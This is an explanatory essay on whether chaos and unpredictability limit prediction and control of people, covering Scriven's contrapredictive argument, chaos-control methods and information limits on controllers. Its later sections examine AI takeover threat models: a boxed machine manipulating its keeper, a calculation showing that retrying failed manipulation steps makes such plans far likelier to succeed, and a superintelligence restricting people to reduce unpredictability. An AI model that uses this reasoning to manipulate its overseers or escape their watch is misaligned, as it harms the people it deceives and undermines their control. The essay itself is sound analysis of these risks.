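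Accurate prediction is not enough for a trade. If I know that someone will give whether or not I do, I can predict her gift perfectly, but I have no reason to give anything in return. To trade, I need to know what she would do if she expected me not to give. I may learn that better from general knowledge of her character than from a simulation of her actual day, in which that situation might never arise.

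### People determined to prove the predictor wrong

The people discussed so far have not tried to avoid being predicted. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) calls a person contrapredictive if their strongest wish is to do something other than what a predictor expects. For example, an insurance company that refuses to cover a bad driver in effect tells him that it expects another accident. If he drives more carefully to prove the company wrong, he may succeed.

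The driver knows what the company expects, but Scriven argues that a prediction can fail even when the predictor keeps it secret. Suppose the person being predicted knows everything the predictor knows about her, and can do the same calculation before she chooses between a job at home and one abroad. If the information implies that she will take the job at home, she will work this out and take the one abroad. The prediction is then false, so at least some of the information must be false. If all of it is true, it can't imply any particular choice.

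The predictor cannot solve this problem by working out a prediction and then reversing it, because the person can duplicate the reversal too. However many times the predictor reverses its prediction, she does the opposite of the final one. A third party who knows the predictor's final prediction can often predict her, but only if she either is not also trying to defy the third party or does not know what the third party knows.

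Scriven believed that this refuted Laplace's picture of perfect prediction but not determinism, since an observer may be able to give an exact explanation of the person's choice afterwards.

### How much each side has to compute

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), reply that Scriven tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person can both have enough time and computing power at once. The predictor needs enough to finish its calculation, because Scriven wants to show that the choice is unpredictable in principle. The person needs enough to duplicate that calculation and make the prediction fail. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that both can have enough, because each must allow for what the other computes.

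Suppose a predictor and a person must each work through the other's reasoning, and each can finish only if it can perform more steps than the other, so they can't both finish. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps and the person can do 900, it predicts her correctly before she can work out what it expects. If she can do 1,100, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess.

For any predictor there could be a person who defeats it, and for any person there could be a predictor who defeats her. Scriven wanted to show that a single person could defeat every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson consider giving this person unlimited time, so that she can always wait for the predictor to finish or give up. But a predictor could have unlimited time too, and then, unless Scriven's assumption is true after all, neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible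 even in principle.

Their reply seems to me decisive against the claim that some person is unpredictable in principle, but Scriven's argument still describes a real contest.

Ruth cannot reproduce a supercomputer's calculation in her head, so a simulator that kept its forecast secret would have the advantage. To counter it, she would need her own machine and a good idea of what information the simulator had about her. Scriven expects real opponents, such as generals and poker players, to be more evenly matched.

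### Telling a person what she will do

A person who is trying to be unpredictable has a much easier task if the predictor tells her the forecast. Let *f*(*x*) be what she does after hearing the prediction *x*. The prediction can be correct only if *f*(*x*) = *x*. If Ruth hates the idea of moving abroad, she stays at home whatever anyone tells her, so "home" is a correct prediction. If she is determined to do the opposite of what is predicted, *f*(home) is abroad and *f*(abroad) is home, so neither prediction can be correct.

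Someone who can falsify a definite prediction of her choice may still fail to falsify a prediction of the odds. Scriven suggests that if a predictor says she will choose from one half of the options *r*% of the time, she can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time instead. But if the predictor says 50%, this rule makes the prediction true. To falsify every possible prediction of the odds, she needs a rule that makes her actual odds jump at some point as the predicted odds change. For example, she could always stay at home if the predicted probability of staying is 50% or less, and always leave if it is higher.

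The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct election forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if they saw no poll, and she loses half a point for every point the poll predicts above 50%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because she would then get 55%, but a forecast of about 56.7% would be right. Scriven replies that people may react suddenly at the point where a forecast changes from defeat to victory. If she would get 55% when the poll predicts defeat and 45% when it predicts victory, the pollster cannot publish a correct forecast.

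A prediction can influence the event it predicts. The philosopher Karl Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the legendary king whose parents helped to fulfil a prophecy by trying to prevent it. According to Scriven, Popper also studied the limits that arise because a predicting computer is a physical system. For instance, a computer that tries to predict its own future must allow for the changes that the calculation makes to its state.

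Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued that a person can reject a prediction about herself without being mistaken, even if she has no wish to defy it. Suppose the simulator gives Ruth a complete description of her brain at noon. If she reads and believes it, her brain changes, and the description may no longer be accurate. The simulator could instead look for a description that would become accurate if she believed it. But that description would be inaccurate if she didn't believe it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. The argument is more convincing for the detailed state of her brain than for her choice, since believing that she will stay at home need not change her mind about staying.

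None of these limits requires chaos. A programmer could write a short program that reads a prediction of its own output, A or B, and prints the other letter. The program is deterministic, and its computer corrects small errors instead of amplifying them, but nobody can give it a correct prediction. Anyone who knows which prediction it will read can still write down the correct answer and seal it in an envelope. Hiding the prediction does not help with a chaotic system, because the forecaster does not know the correct answer.

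### Tossing a coin

A person who cannot duplicate the predictor's calculation can let a random source choose for her. If the source picks among *n* options with equal chances, no predictor can expect to be right more than 1/*n* of the time. If she is choosing between two jobs, the limit is 50%. If the source picks the job at home 70% of the time, the limit is 70%.

Scriven points out that adding options lowers the limit. In his example, a missile defence has a 75% chance of stopping an attack if the defenders concentrate it on the right city. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time, and with five cities the rate falls to 15%.

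The quality of the random source matters. A machine that measured a coin's motion closely enough after the toss might predict how it would land, but nobody could do the same with a quantum device. Scriven thinks people can fairly easily invent a random procedure in their heads, but the patterns in people's button presses suggest this is harder than he thinks.

Lewis and Richardson observe that this strategy makes a person only as unpredictable as her random source. It also leaves the odds easy to predict. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin to choose between two jobs, a forecaster who knows this can expect 500 to choose each job, give or take about 30. A forecaster may also know Ruth well enough to predict that she will toss the coin, dislike the result and ignore it. In the original version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor who foresees that the player will randomise leaves the opaque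 box empty.

A random source makes it easy to show that some human behaviour is unpredictable. Even if Ruth's brain were as regular as a clock, she could make her choice depend on a quantum device, and no simulation of her brain would reveal the result. But if she preferred one option, the device might give her the other. Suppose the job at home is worth 10 to her and the job abroad 6, and that the simulator would otherwise foresee her choice. A fair coin gives her an average of 8, plus half of whatever she gains by surprising the simulator. She should toss it only if surprising the simulator is worth more than 4 to her, the difference between the two jobs. If the jobs are nearly tied, she loses almost nothing by tossing the coin, but the noise in her own brain may already have made that choice hard to predict.

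## Steering a chaotic system without forecasting it

If Ruth tosses a coin to choose between her two job offers, nobody can forecast the result. But a recruiter who wants her to go abroad doesn't need a forecast. He can telephone her after the coin lands and try to change her mind if it came up "home", as long as he learns the result while there is still time to act.

Engineers call this *feedback control*. A controller observes a system, applies a correction, and repeats. A person balancing a broom on a fingertip does the same. She only has to see which way the broom is leaning and know how far it will tip before her hand can move, even though she could not say where it would end up after ten seconds without her help. By the horizon formula, forecasting a system for a hundred Lyapunov times requires a starting error about 10⁴³ times smaller than the error the forecaster can tolerate. A controller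 that corrects the system every Lyapunov time needs measurements only about 2.7 times finer than the error it can tolerate, and somewhat finer if there is noise.

### The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke

A chaotic system keeps passing close to regular patterns without settling into any of them. Each is an *unstable periodic orbit*, a cycle that the system would repeat forever if it were exactly on it. Any small deviation from the cycle grows. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of these orbits. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to keep a system on one of them with small adjustments to a single setting, such as a voltage.

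The experimenter first records the system and looks for moments when it nearly repeats itself, which reveal some of the orbits. She picks the one she wants, then measures how quickly errors grow near it and how a slight change in the setting shifts it. She waits until the system comes close to the chosen orbit, then changes the setting just enough to bring it back at the next step, and repeats this at every later step. She doesn't need the system's equations, because she can estimate all of this from recordings of one variable.

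Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with the logistic map, using a multiplier of 3.8 instead of 4. The simplest orbit is a single value, 0.7368, which the rule turns into itself. Near this value, each step multiplies a small deviation by −1.8, so the run jumps from one side to the other and gets further away each time. Raising the multiplier by an amount Δ adds about 0.194Δ to the next value. The two effects cancel if

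Δ = (1.8/0.194) × (*x* − 0.7368) ≈ 9.28 × (*x* − 0.7368)

Suppose a run has wandered to 0.74, and the controller then switches on.

| Step | Without control | With control | Multiplier the controller applies next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7400 | 0.7400 | 3.8293 |
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7368 | 3.7992 |
| 2 | 0.7470 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 4 | 0.7692 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 6 | 0.8341 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 8 | 0.9475 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |

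The largest adjustment is less than 1% of the multiplier. To switch to a different orbit later, the experimenter can turn the control off, wait until the run comes near the new orbit, and turn on a new set of corrections. This would not work in a system already settled in a stable cycle, because small adjustments would only shift the cycle slightly.

The controller must wait for the system to come close to the target orbit before it can act. With a multiplier of 4, for which mathematicians know the long-run pattern of values exactly, a run comes within 0.001 of its resting value about once in 680 steps. If the controller can make adjustments ten times as large, it can act from ten times as far away, and the average wait falls to about 68 steps. Boccaletti and colleagues describe *targeting* methods, which shorten the wait by orders of magnitude by using small pushes to direct the system towards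 the orbit. These methods exploit the system's sensitivity, but they also need a forecast that stays accurate until the system reaches the orbit.

In systems with more variables, errors usually shrink in some directions and grow in others. The controller only has to cancel the growing part, and the system then approaches the orbit by itself. The control holds despite noise as long as the noise always stays below a limit set by the largest adjustment allowed. If an occasional larger disturbance knocks the system away from the orbit, the controller has to wait for the system to return. In simulations of this case, Ott and colleagues found long regular stretches broken by bursts of chaos. They add that the method does not work if such large disturbances are frequent.

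### From a metal ribbon to brain tissue

In 1990, experimenters controlled chaos in the laboratory for the first time, using a metal ribbon whose stiffness depends on a magnetic field. They had no equations for the ribbon's motion, but they could hold it in a cycle that repeated after one step or in another that repeated after two, and switch between them at will. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists later successes with an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction, though the systems were often slow to settle.

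Brain tissue is much harder to control. Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2003), in *Manipulating Epileptiform Bursting in the Rat Hippocampus Using Chaos Control*, kept thin slices of rat hippocampus in a potassium-rich bath, which makes large groups of neurons fire together in bursts at irregular intervals of up to several seconds. These bursts resemble the abnormal spikes between seizures in the EEG of people with epilepsy. The researchers tried to make the intervals equal. Whenever an interval strayed too far from the target, a computer calculated when the next burst should come and triggered it with a brief electric pulse.

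The intervals became less variable, but at best the slices seemed to keep to a regular cycle for only six to twelve bursts. When Slutzky and colleagues narrowed the range of intervals they would accept from 200 milliseconds to 2, the computer triggered nearly every burst. It was then working as a pacemaker, which forces a rhythm without using chaos theory. An experiment published in 1994 had seemed to control similar slices much better. Slutzky and colleagues point out that the published results did not show which bursts were natural, so the controller in that experiment may also have been triggering nearly all of them.

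Control might have been difficult because the slices had no unstable orbits to hold them on. To check, Slutzky and colleagues forced the intervals onto 102 estimated targets, then onto arbitrary values nearby. The next natural intervals moved away by a median of 0.26 seconds from the targets and 0.40 seconds from the arbitrary values. This suggests that many of the targets were real. But the difference was clear only when the arbitrary interval was shorter than the target, so it may have arisen because bursts triggered in quick succession tired the tissue. The researchers attribute the difficulty to noise and to slow changes in the slices that kept moving the target. They think an intact brain might be steadier, since cutting a slice severs many of the connections that regulate the tissue.

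*Adaptive Electric Field Control of Epileptic Seizures* (Gluckman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2001) describes a method that does not use unstable orbits. The researchers continuously recorded activity in hippocampal slices and adjusted an electric field in proportion to it, which appeared to give lasting relief from seizure-like events. In both experiments, the researchers controlled the combined activity of many neurons but did not choose which ones fired, and a slice of tissue has no thoughts or behaviour to control.

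### How much information a controller needs

A theorem from control engineering states how much a controller must learn at each step. Take a system in which

*x*(*k* + 1) = *a* *x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*)

where *x*(*k*) is the deviation from the target at step *k*, *a* is the factor by which a deviation grows, and *u*(*k*) is the correction. The *data-rate theorem* says that if |*a*| is greater than 1, the controller can keep the deviation under control only if it receives more than log₂|*a*| bits per step.

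The proof tracks the controller's uncertainty about *x*. Suppose the controller knows that *x* lies in an interval of width *w*. One step later the interval is |*a*|*w* wide. The correction shifts every possible position by the same amount, so it moves the interval without narrowing it. Only new information can narrow it. A message of *R* bits can distinguish 2ᴿ parts of the interval, which leaves an uncertainty of |*a*|*w*/2ᴿ. This is smaller than *w* only if 2ᴿ is greater than |*a*|.

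In the pinball calculation, each bounce multiplied an error by at least five. With *a* = 5, the controller needs more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce. A forecaster loses information at the same rate, but to predict 100 bounces she needs all 232 bits at the start, which means knowing the ball's position 10⁷⁰ times more precisely than the error she can tolerate. The controller can collect the same 232 bits a few at a time, so no single measurement has to be very precise.

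The controller can also cope with noise, because each new measurement includes the effects of past disturbances. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that the smallest number of different messages that will stabilize a noisy system is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one. For the pinball that is six messages, or about 2.6 bits. If *a* is less than 2, two messages are enough: "left" and "right". For example, suppose *a* is 1.5 and each disturbance is at most one unit. If the controller knows that *x* is within *C* units of the target, and moves it by 0.75*C* towards the target, *x* will be within 0.75*C* + 1 units at the next step. Repeating this brings the limit down to four units, where it stays. Rare, very large disturbances can still push the system outside the limit, so Kostina and colleagues add a periodic check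 and a way to search for the system if it has escaped.

If errors can grow in several directions, the information rates needed to correct them add up, so controlling every spike in a brain would require a very high rate. Monteforte and Wolf's balanced networks lost roughly one bit per spike. If Ruth's cortex did the same, and each of its 16 billion neurons fired once a second, a controller would need about 16 billion bits a second to keep them all in a chosen pattern. It would also need an equally wide range of corrections, because a controller with only four possible actions can do no better than one that receives only four possible messages. By comparison, someone who speaks three words a second from a vocabulary of 50,000 transmits fewer than 50 bits a second.

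This comparison extends the theorem beyond the systems for which it has a simple proof. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that in nonlinear systems, holding a system at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Even so, the discrepancy is more than a hundred million to one, so almost certainly nobody could control Ruth's individual spikes by talking to her.

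### What a controller could do through speech and images

AI Impacts states two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must act faster than the Lyapunov time, and its input must be the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. AI Impacts concludes that completely controlling a brain is impossible, because it would require precise microscopic inputs at some places inside the brain.

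The first condition is roughly right. If the controller in the logistic map example acts one step late, it applies the correction for 0.74 when the run has already moved to 0.7311. The next value then misses the target by 0.016, compared with 0.010 with no correction. A controller can allow for a delay by predicting what happens in the meantime, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the delay gets longer.

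The second condition is too strict. Someone balancing a broom in the wind only has to move it along the direction in which it is falling; she does not have to produce an opposing wind. Boccaletti and colleagues describe orbits that small adjustments cannot stabilise because changing the available setting moves the system almost entirely in directions other than the unstable one. Similarly, turning up the heating in Ruth's room would do little to change her mind about a job.

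A controller also needs a good model of how the system responds near its present state. If all that is known about *a* is that it lies between 4.5 and 5.5, a deviation of exactly one unit could become anything from 4.5 to 5.5 units, so even a perfect measurement leaves a one-unit range of possible deviations at the next step. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies how much information a controller needs when its model is uncertain in this way. The model does not have to be useful for long forecasts, because the controller keeps replacing its predictions with observations.

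A person who reaches Ruth only through speech and images cannot meet these conditions for steering her spikes. He can't observe the spikes, and he doesn't know how a given word would affect a given neuron. He is also too slow, because a sentence takes longer to say than the 400 milliseconds after which the activity of Nolte's simulated circuit no longer depended on its starting state. Sensory input does influence the timing of some spikes, as the experiments on whisker touch showed, but mainly early in the sensory pathways and when the stimulus is sudden.

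The recruiter has a much better chance of steering Ruth's decision. A preference about where to live usually changes over hours or days, so he can telephone often enough to keep up with it. He can observe it, imperfectly, by asking her, and he can influence it by what he says. If Ruth says at breakfast that she would miss her family, he can offer to pay for flights home. If at ten she is worrying about rent, he can offer a flat. He could not have predicted at midnight what would worry her at ten, but he only needs to respond once she tells him. His weakest point is probably his model of her. He may not know whether a second call will reassure her or annoy her, and the digital twins built from long questionnaires missed most of what was stable and particular about people. Ruth can also mislead him or stop answering the phone.

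AI Impacts adds that if the uncertainty about a person comes mainly from her surroundings, someone else may be able to control them. An employer who sets Ruth's hours and chooses her colleagues has a steadier influence over her than someone who can only send her messages.

### Constant corrections or a lasting change

Control of an unstable orbit lasts only as long as the corrections continue. If the experimenter switched off the controller in the logistic map, any tiny remaining error would grow by a factor of 1.8 at each step, and the run would soon become chaotic again. A recruiter trying to control what Ruth thought about from minute to minute would have the same problem whenever Ruth put down the phone.

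Moving a system into a stable state and leaving it there takes far less information. If |*a*| is less than 1, deviations shrink by themselves, and the controller needs no messages to hold the system in place. Choosing one of eight stable states takes three bits in total, however long the system stays there. If the recruiter gets Ruth to sign the contract, then her lease, salary and new friends will help keep her abroad without further calls from him.

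A system in a stable state is hard to move because it resists small pushes. A push must be strong enough to carry the system over the boundary into another state, or must come when the system is already near that boundary. Ruth is near such a boundary the night before she has to choose between two jobs, but she will be harder to move once she has settled into either one. The boundary may also be hard to locate, and someone who misjudges it can push a person the wrong way. For example, pressing Ruth to accept a job might convince her that something is wrong with it.

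A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay applies the distinction to artificial intelligence. If a machine only slightly more intelligent than people could not guide a person into a lasting state, and had to keep intervening because of the chaos in her mind, the commenter argues that a retreat in the countryside would be enough to free her from its influence. The commenter calls this condition "a big if", and it does seem doubtful as a general rule, because people keep many attitudes for weeks without anyone reinforcing them. This does not show that an outsider could have chosen those attitudes, but an outsider who did manage to change one might not have to do so again.

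### Whether sensitivity helps or hinders steering

Another commenter suggests calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because someone who knows the dynamics and the present state can direct them with an arbitrarily weak influence. Boccaletti and colleagues make a similar point and describe an electrical oscillator that can be steered this way. Without intervention, it produces an apparently random sequence of positive and negative voltage peaks. An operator can choose the sequence by applying small pulses, and so encode any message in ones and zeros.

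Other commenters reply that this works only with continual intervention, and that nobody can control a system beyond their ability to predict it. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish a single push from a series of corrections. Suppose errors double at each step. A push of one millionth of a unit then moves the system by about one unit after 20 steps. If the person pushing knows the starting state to within a ten-millionth, and there is no noise, she can decide roughly where the system ends up. If she knows it only to within a hundred-thousandth, her uncertainty is ten times as large as her push, and waiting longer doesn't help because both grow at the same rate. Noise at later steps adds to her uncertainty.

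This is why changing Ruth's life is much easier than changing it in a chosen way. Someone who moves a chair by a few centimetres before the conference dinner may well affect where she sits, whom she meets and which job she takes. But unless he can predict these effects, moving the chair is as likely to lead her to a job at home as to one abroad.

A controller that corrects repeatedly does not have to overcome the accumulated effect of every disturbance. If errors double at each step, a disturbance has doubled by the time the next correction takes effect. The controller can still hold the system near a target if its largest correction is more than twice the largest disturbance in a single step, and if it measures the deviation accurately enough. Sensitivity therefore lets weak inputs produce large effects, but only where the disturbances are weaker still. It also raises the amount of information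 the controller needs, since log₂|*a*| increases with |*a*|. Control does require prediction, as the commenter says, but only over the time between one correction and the next.

Steering is harder when other people are steering too. One commenter argues that a small intervention will achieve little against controllers who observe and respond faster, even much less intelligent ones, unless it disables them. Ruth's sister may call an hour after the recruiter and undo the effect of what he said. Ruth also corrects herself, by sleeping on the decision or rereading the contract. The same commenter adds that people can make themselves harder to influence by basing their choices on a source of randomness that nobody else can affect. But if the recruiter finds out before noon how the coin landed, he can still try to change her mind.

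## Whether unpredictability limits a very capable agent's power over people

Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence with as much reasoning ability, memory and computing power as physics allows. They argue that chaos would still limit some of its skills, including its ability to predict and control people, although people often assume that such an agent could do anything. Their argument has five steps.

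1. Errors in a forecast of a chaotic system grow exponentially, so a forecast of exactly what the system will do fails after a limited time, and better data extend it only a little.
2. No agent that obeys the laws of physics can remove every error.
3. The human brain is chaotic in ways that affect some of what people do.
4. So no agent, however intelligent, can forecast those parts of behaviour in detail beyond a certain time, and any skill that depends on such forecasts has a ceiling.
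5. Plans that need particular people to react in exactly the right way will therefore fail, and even a superintelligence may find people hard to manipulate.

Mathematicians can prove the first step for simple systems such as the logistic map, and well-tested physics supports the second. The third is an empirical claim that Heninger and Johnson call likely but do not claim to have established. Experiments support it strongly for the timing of spikes and much less strongly for decisions. The fourth follows from the others, but it leaves open which skills depend on detailed forecasts, and most critics attack the argument on that point. Heninger and Johnson are also cautious about manipulation, saying only that unpredictability "might make it harder".

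AI Impacts uses three games to explain what a ceiling means. Most people learn as children how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a machine can't do much better. In chess, the best computers have been stronger than the best humans since 1997, so human skill was well below the ceiling. In pinball, AI Impacts argues, superior intelligence is little help because nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. A superintelligence's power over people depends partly on whether dealing with people is more like chess or pinball.

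### Whether the argument proves too much

One critic replaces "superintelligence" in the argument with "human beings". It would then follow that human beings can't carry out ambitious plans, because chaos is common, plans require forecasts, and nobody can forecast a chaotic system for long. But people have built cities and travelled to the moon, so the argument must be flawed or show less than it appears to.

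AI Impacts expects this objection and gives three reasons why people can still predict one another. The relevant parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically. If they are, their activity may still have steady statistics. And a person can use her own brain as a model of someone else's. For example, Ruth's sister can imagine having the two job offers and notice which she would want. AI Impacts suggests that a model structured very differently from a human brain might do this less well.

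The last reason would give people an advantage over machines, but probably a small one. Ruth's sister will mispredict Ruth wherever the two differ, for instance if she loves travelling and Ruth does not. A machine could learn from the recorded choices of millions of people, including many who resemble Ruth more than her sister does.

AI Impacts also argues that rules of thumb about people may work better than a detailed brain simulation over any period longer than the Lyapunov time, which it puts at less than a second for neurons. It compares these rules to averages of past weather, which predict weather in the distant future better than a weather model does. However, the horizon formula allows a forecast to last many Lyapunov times if the starting error is small enough. More importantly, a superintelligence could use rules of thumb too, and it might find better ones.

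These answers keep the argument from being absurd, but they also weaken it. If people can find enough regularity in a partly chaotic world to reach the moon, a more capable agent may find more. To rule that out, Heninger and Johnson would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularity. The critic points out that this would also imply that human progress is about to stop, which few people believe.

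Some subjects that once seemed hopeless to predict have become predictable. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) gives the example of weather forecasting, which relied mostly on guesswork and intuition until meteorologists developed a theory they could use to decide what to measure. People who could not yet forecast the next day's weather could not see where the present limit on forecasts lies. Similarly, people's failures to predict each other do not by themselves show where the limit on predicting human behaviour lies.

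### How experts play pinball

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even if the ball's path is unpredictable after a dozen bounces. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and sends the ball back to the flippers. They score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball, and try to keep it out of the others. Heninger sees this as support for his view, because players improve only in the parts of the game that aren't chaotic. He concludes that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

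Heninger's critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Good players perform consistently even though they cannot predict the ball's path among the disks. One critic claims that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and that only tiredness stops them. The critic also asks whether Heninger would have concluded anything different if the limit on prediction had been 1,200 bounces instead of 12, a change that would make no difference to a player who catches the ball after every shot.

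The disagreement is partly about what the player is trying to do. In Heninger's idealised game, the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the three disks for as long as possible, so the prediction horizon limits the score, whereas in the real game the player can score points by any available route. An agent that wanted to decide Ruth's every thought would be playing the idealised game. A recruiter who only wants her signature can look for something like the ramp, which might be a salary large enough that most people in her position would accept the offer whatever else was on their minds.

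He may not even have to play. *Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists dozens of ways to get credit for a high score without skill, such as paying a professional to play, moving the ball with a magnet, reprogramming the machine or editing a photograph of the display. Similarly, the recruiter's company could buy the firm that offered Ruth the job at home and withdraw the offer. The company would not need a model of Ruth to do this, but the firm's owners would have to agree to sell.

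Heninger and Johnson's best answer is that other people can make the predictable routes less reliable. Heninger notes that some pinball ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and guesses that designers added this to restore the chaos. A bank that has lost money to a particular fraud can likewise change its procedures. But this protection depends on someone noticing the route and closing it, rather than on chaos in people's brains.

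### Plans that allow for several outcomes

AI Impacts describes a story it has heard people tell but has not found in writing. A machine confined to a computer says something to its keeper. The remark slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person she meets, and this starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous, because at some point the machine's plan will depend on something inherently unpredictable.

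A calculation shows how fragile such a plan is, even if each step is fairly predictable. Suppose 20 people in turn must react as the machine intends, and it can be 90% sure of each reaction. If one wrong reaction ruins the plan, the chance of success is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Greater intelligence would help only if it could raise the 90%, and chaos may prevent that for some reactions.

Now suppose the machine can detect when a person doesn't react as planned and try something else, again with a 90% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole 20-step plan succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With a third attempt available at every step, the figure is 98%. The plan is more likely to succeed because the machine can recover from a wrong prediction, even though its predictions are no more accurate.

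This calculation assumes that a failed attempt does the machine no harm and that each attempt's chance of success is independent of the others. In practice, the first person who finds the machine's requests suspicious may warn the others. A plan that allows for many outcomes also tends to need more messages, money and time than a single clever remark, so people have more chances to notice it. Chaos may therefore prevent the subtlest plans and leave the machine with more conspicuous ones. That would matter most if its keepers let it send only a few messages and watched what happened afterwards.

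Many goals don't require a long forecast. One critic gives the example of hurricane damage. Nobody can forecast a particular storm months ahead, but a government can change taxes and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build houses on the coast. Another commenter says that a person with an obedient superintelligence would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

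AI Impacts suggests that anyone who makes plans, human or machine, has a reason to reduce chaos in the world, because plans work better when less can go wrong. It compares this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. A superintelligence that could not foresee what people would do might therefore prefer to limit what they can do. For instance, it would be easier to control where a million people go by closing roads than by predicting their journeys. Unpredictability gives a sufficiently powerful agent a motive to restrict people, even though it protects them from an agent that cannot do so.

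### How far people are from the ceiling

A limit on a skill keeps a superintelligence's advantage over people small only if people are already close to that limit. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016, much as Heninger and Johnson do, that uncertainty accumulates as we look ahead until more computing no longer helps, and that this limits how intelligently anyone can act. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that such limits exist but replies that people may still be far below them.

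Its main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers took part in a forecasting contest. They gave probabilities for events such as whether Russian forces would enter the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv by a certain date. Tetlock reports their accuracy on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best forecasters, called superforecasters, had an average of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives probability *p* to what actually happens scores

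2(1 − *p*)²

Someone who always gave the correct outcome a probability of about 65% would therefore score 0.25, and with about 57% they would score 0.37.

Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days before an event than the other volunteers were 100 days before, though they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects. Because they were the best of a large group, some of their lead in the first year may have been luck, but they did even better in the second, scoring 0.07. So for political events a few months away, most people's forecasts were much less accurate than was possible, and nobody knows whether the superforecasters had reached the limit of accuracy.

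There may be much less room for better forecasts of events further away. In earlier research, Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task is impossible. They ask us to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. A better method might still exist, so the experts' failure does not quite prove that the task is impossible, but no forecaster could have measured differences as small as those in this example.

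Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied a similar idea to competition between people and machines in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). According to AI Impacts' summary, they argue that extra intelligence helps more with short-term goals, where detailed prediction works, than with long-term goals, where even the best decision-makers rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence is that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve longer time horizons. If they are right, a machine in charge of a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive who had AI advisers for the short-term tasks.

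AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence may be less useful in a chaotic setting, but doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. It suggests another explanation for the Swedish figures, which is that chief executives and politicians may get their jobs partly because of other qualities, such as charm, and few people have every quality. In any case, the figures show who gets these jobs, not how much better a far more intelligent person would do them. AI Impacts adds that the length of time matters less than how chaotic the system is during that time, since an astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but a pinball player can predict the ball's path only a few seconds ahead.

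A small advantage can also add up to a large one over many repetitions. Suppose chance affects a series of even bets so much that the best possible player wins only 52% of them against a good human. After 10,000 bets, the better player can expect to be 400 bets ahead, give or take about 100, and is almost certain to have won overall. Limiting the stronger side to a small advantage protects the weaker side only if the contest is short or a single unlucky loss can put the stronger side out of it.

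In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today, as the horizon formula implies. He also suggests that powerful AI could bring about 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. The two claims are compatible because most of biology does not consist of predicting chaotic systems in detail.

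One commenter makes the same point with an imaginary AI that could do the work of ten trillion clever and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. Physics would still limit how well it could forecast next month's weather, but the commenter argues that it would be far more capable than humanity.

Intelligence can't overcome every limit, as another commenter argues using the board game Go. Even a perfect player will lose to an average one who begins with enough extra stones. Outside the game, the equivalent of stones might be information, money or control of machinery, and an agent that lacks these resources may fail however well it reasons. This limit has nothing to do with chaos, but it is a reason to be careful about what we give such an agent. A third commenter replies that people are trying to give AI systems as many of these resources as they can.

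How much predictions about individual people can improve depends on what is being predicted. Digital twins have missed most of the stable differences between people's attitudes, so a better predictor could improve a good deal there. It could improve much less at predicting a person's choice between two options she likes equally, if noise in her brain decides it. For example, a superintelligence might know Ruth's tastes far better than her sister does and still have to guess which of two equally appealing seats Ruth will take at dinner.

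### Persuasion without a model of the person

The main worry about a machine that could foresee people's responses is that it could choose its words to get whatever response suited its goals. AI Impacts describes how such a machine might emulate someone's brain, try many messages on the emulation, and send the one that works best. AI Impacts argues that this kind of persuasion is impossible if whole brain emulation is impossible.

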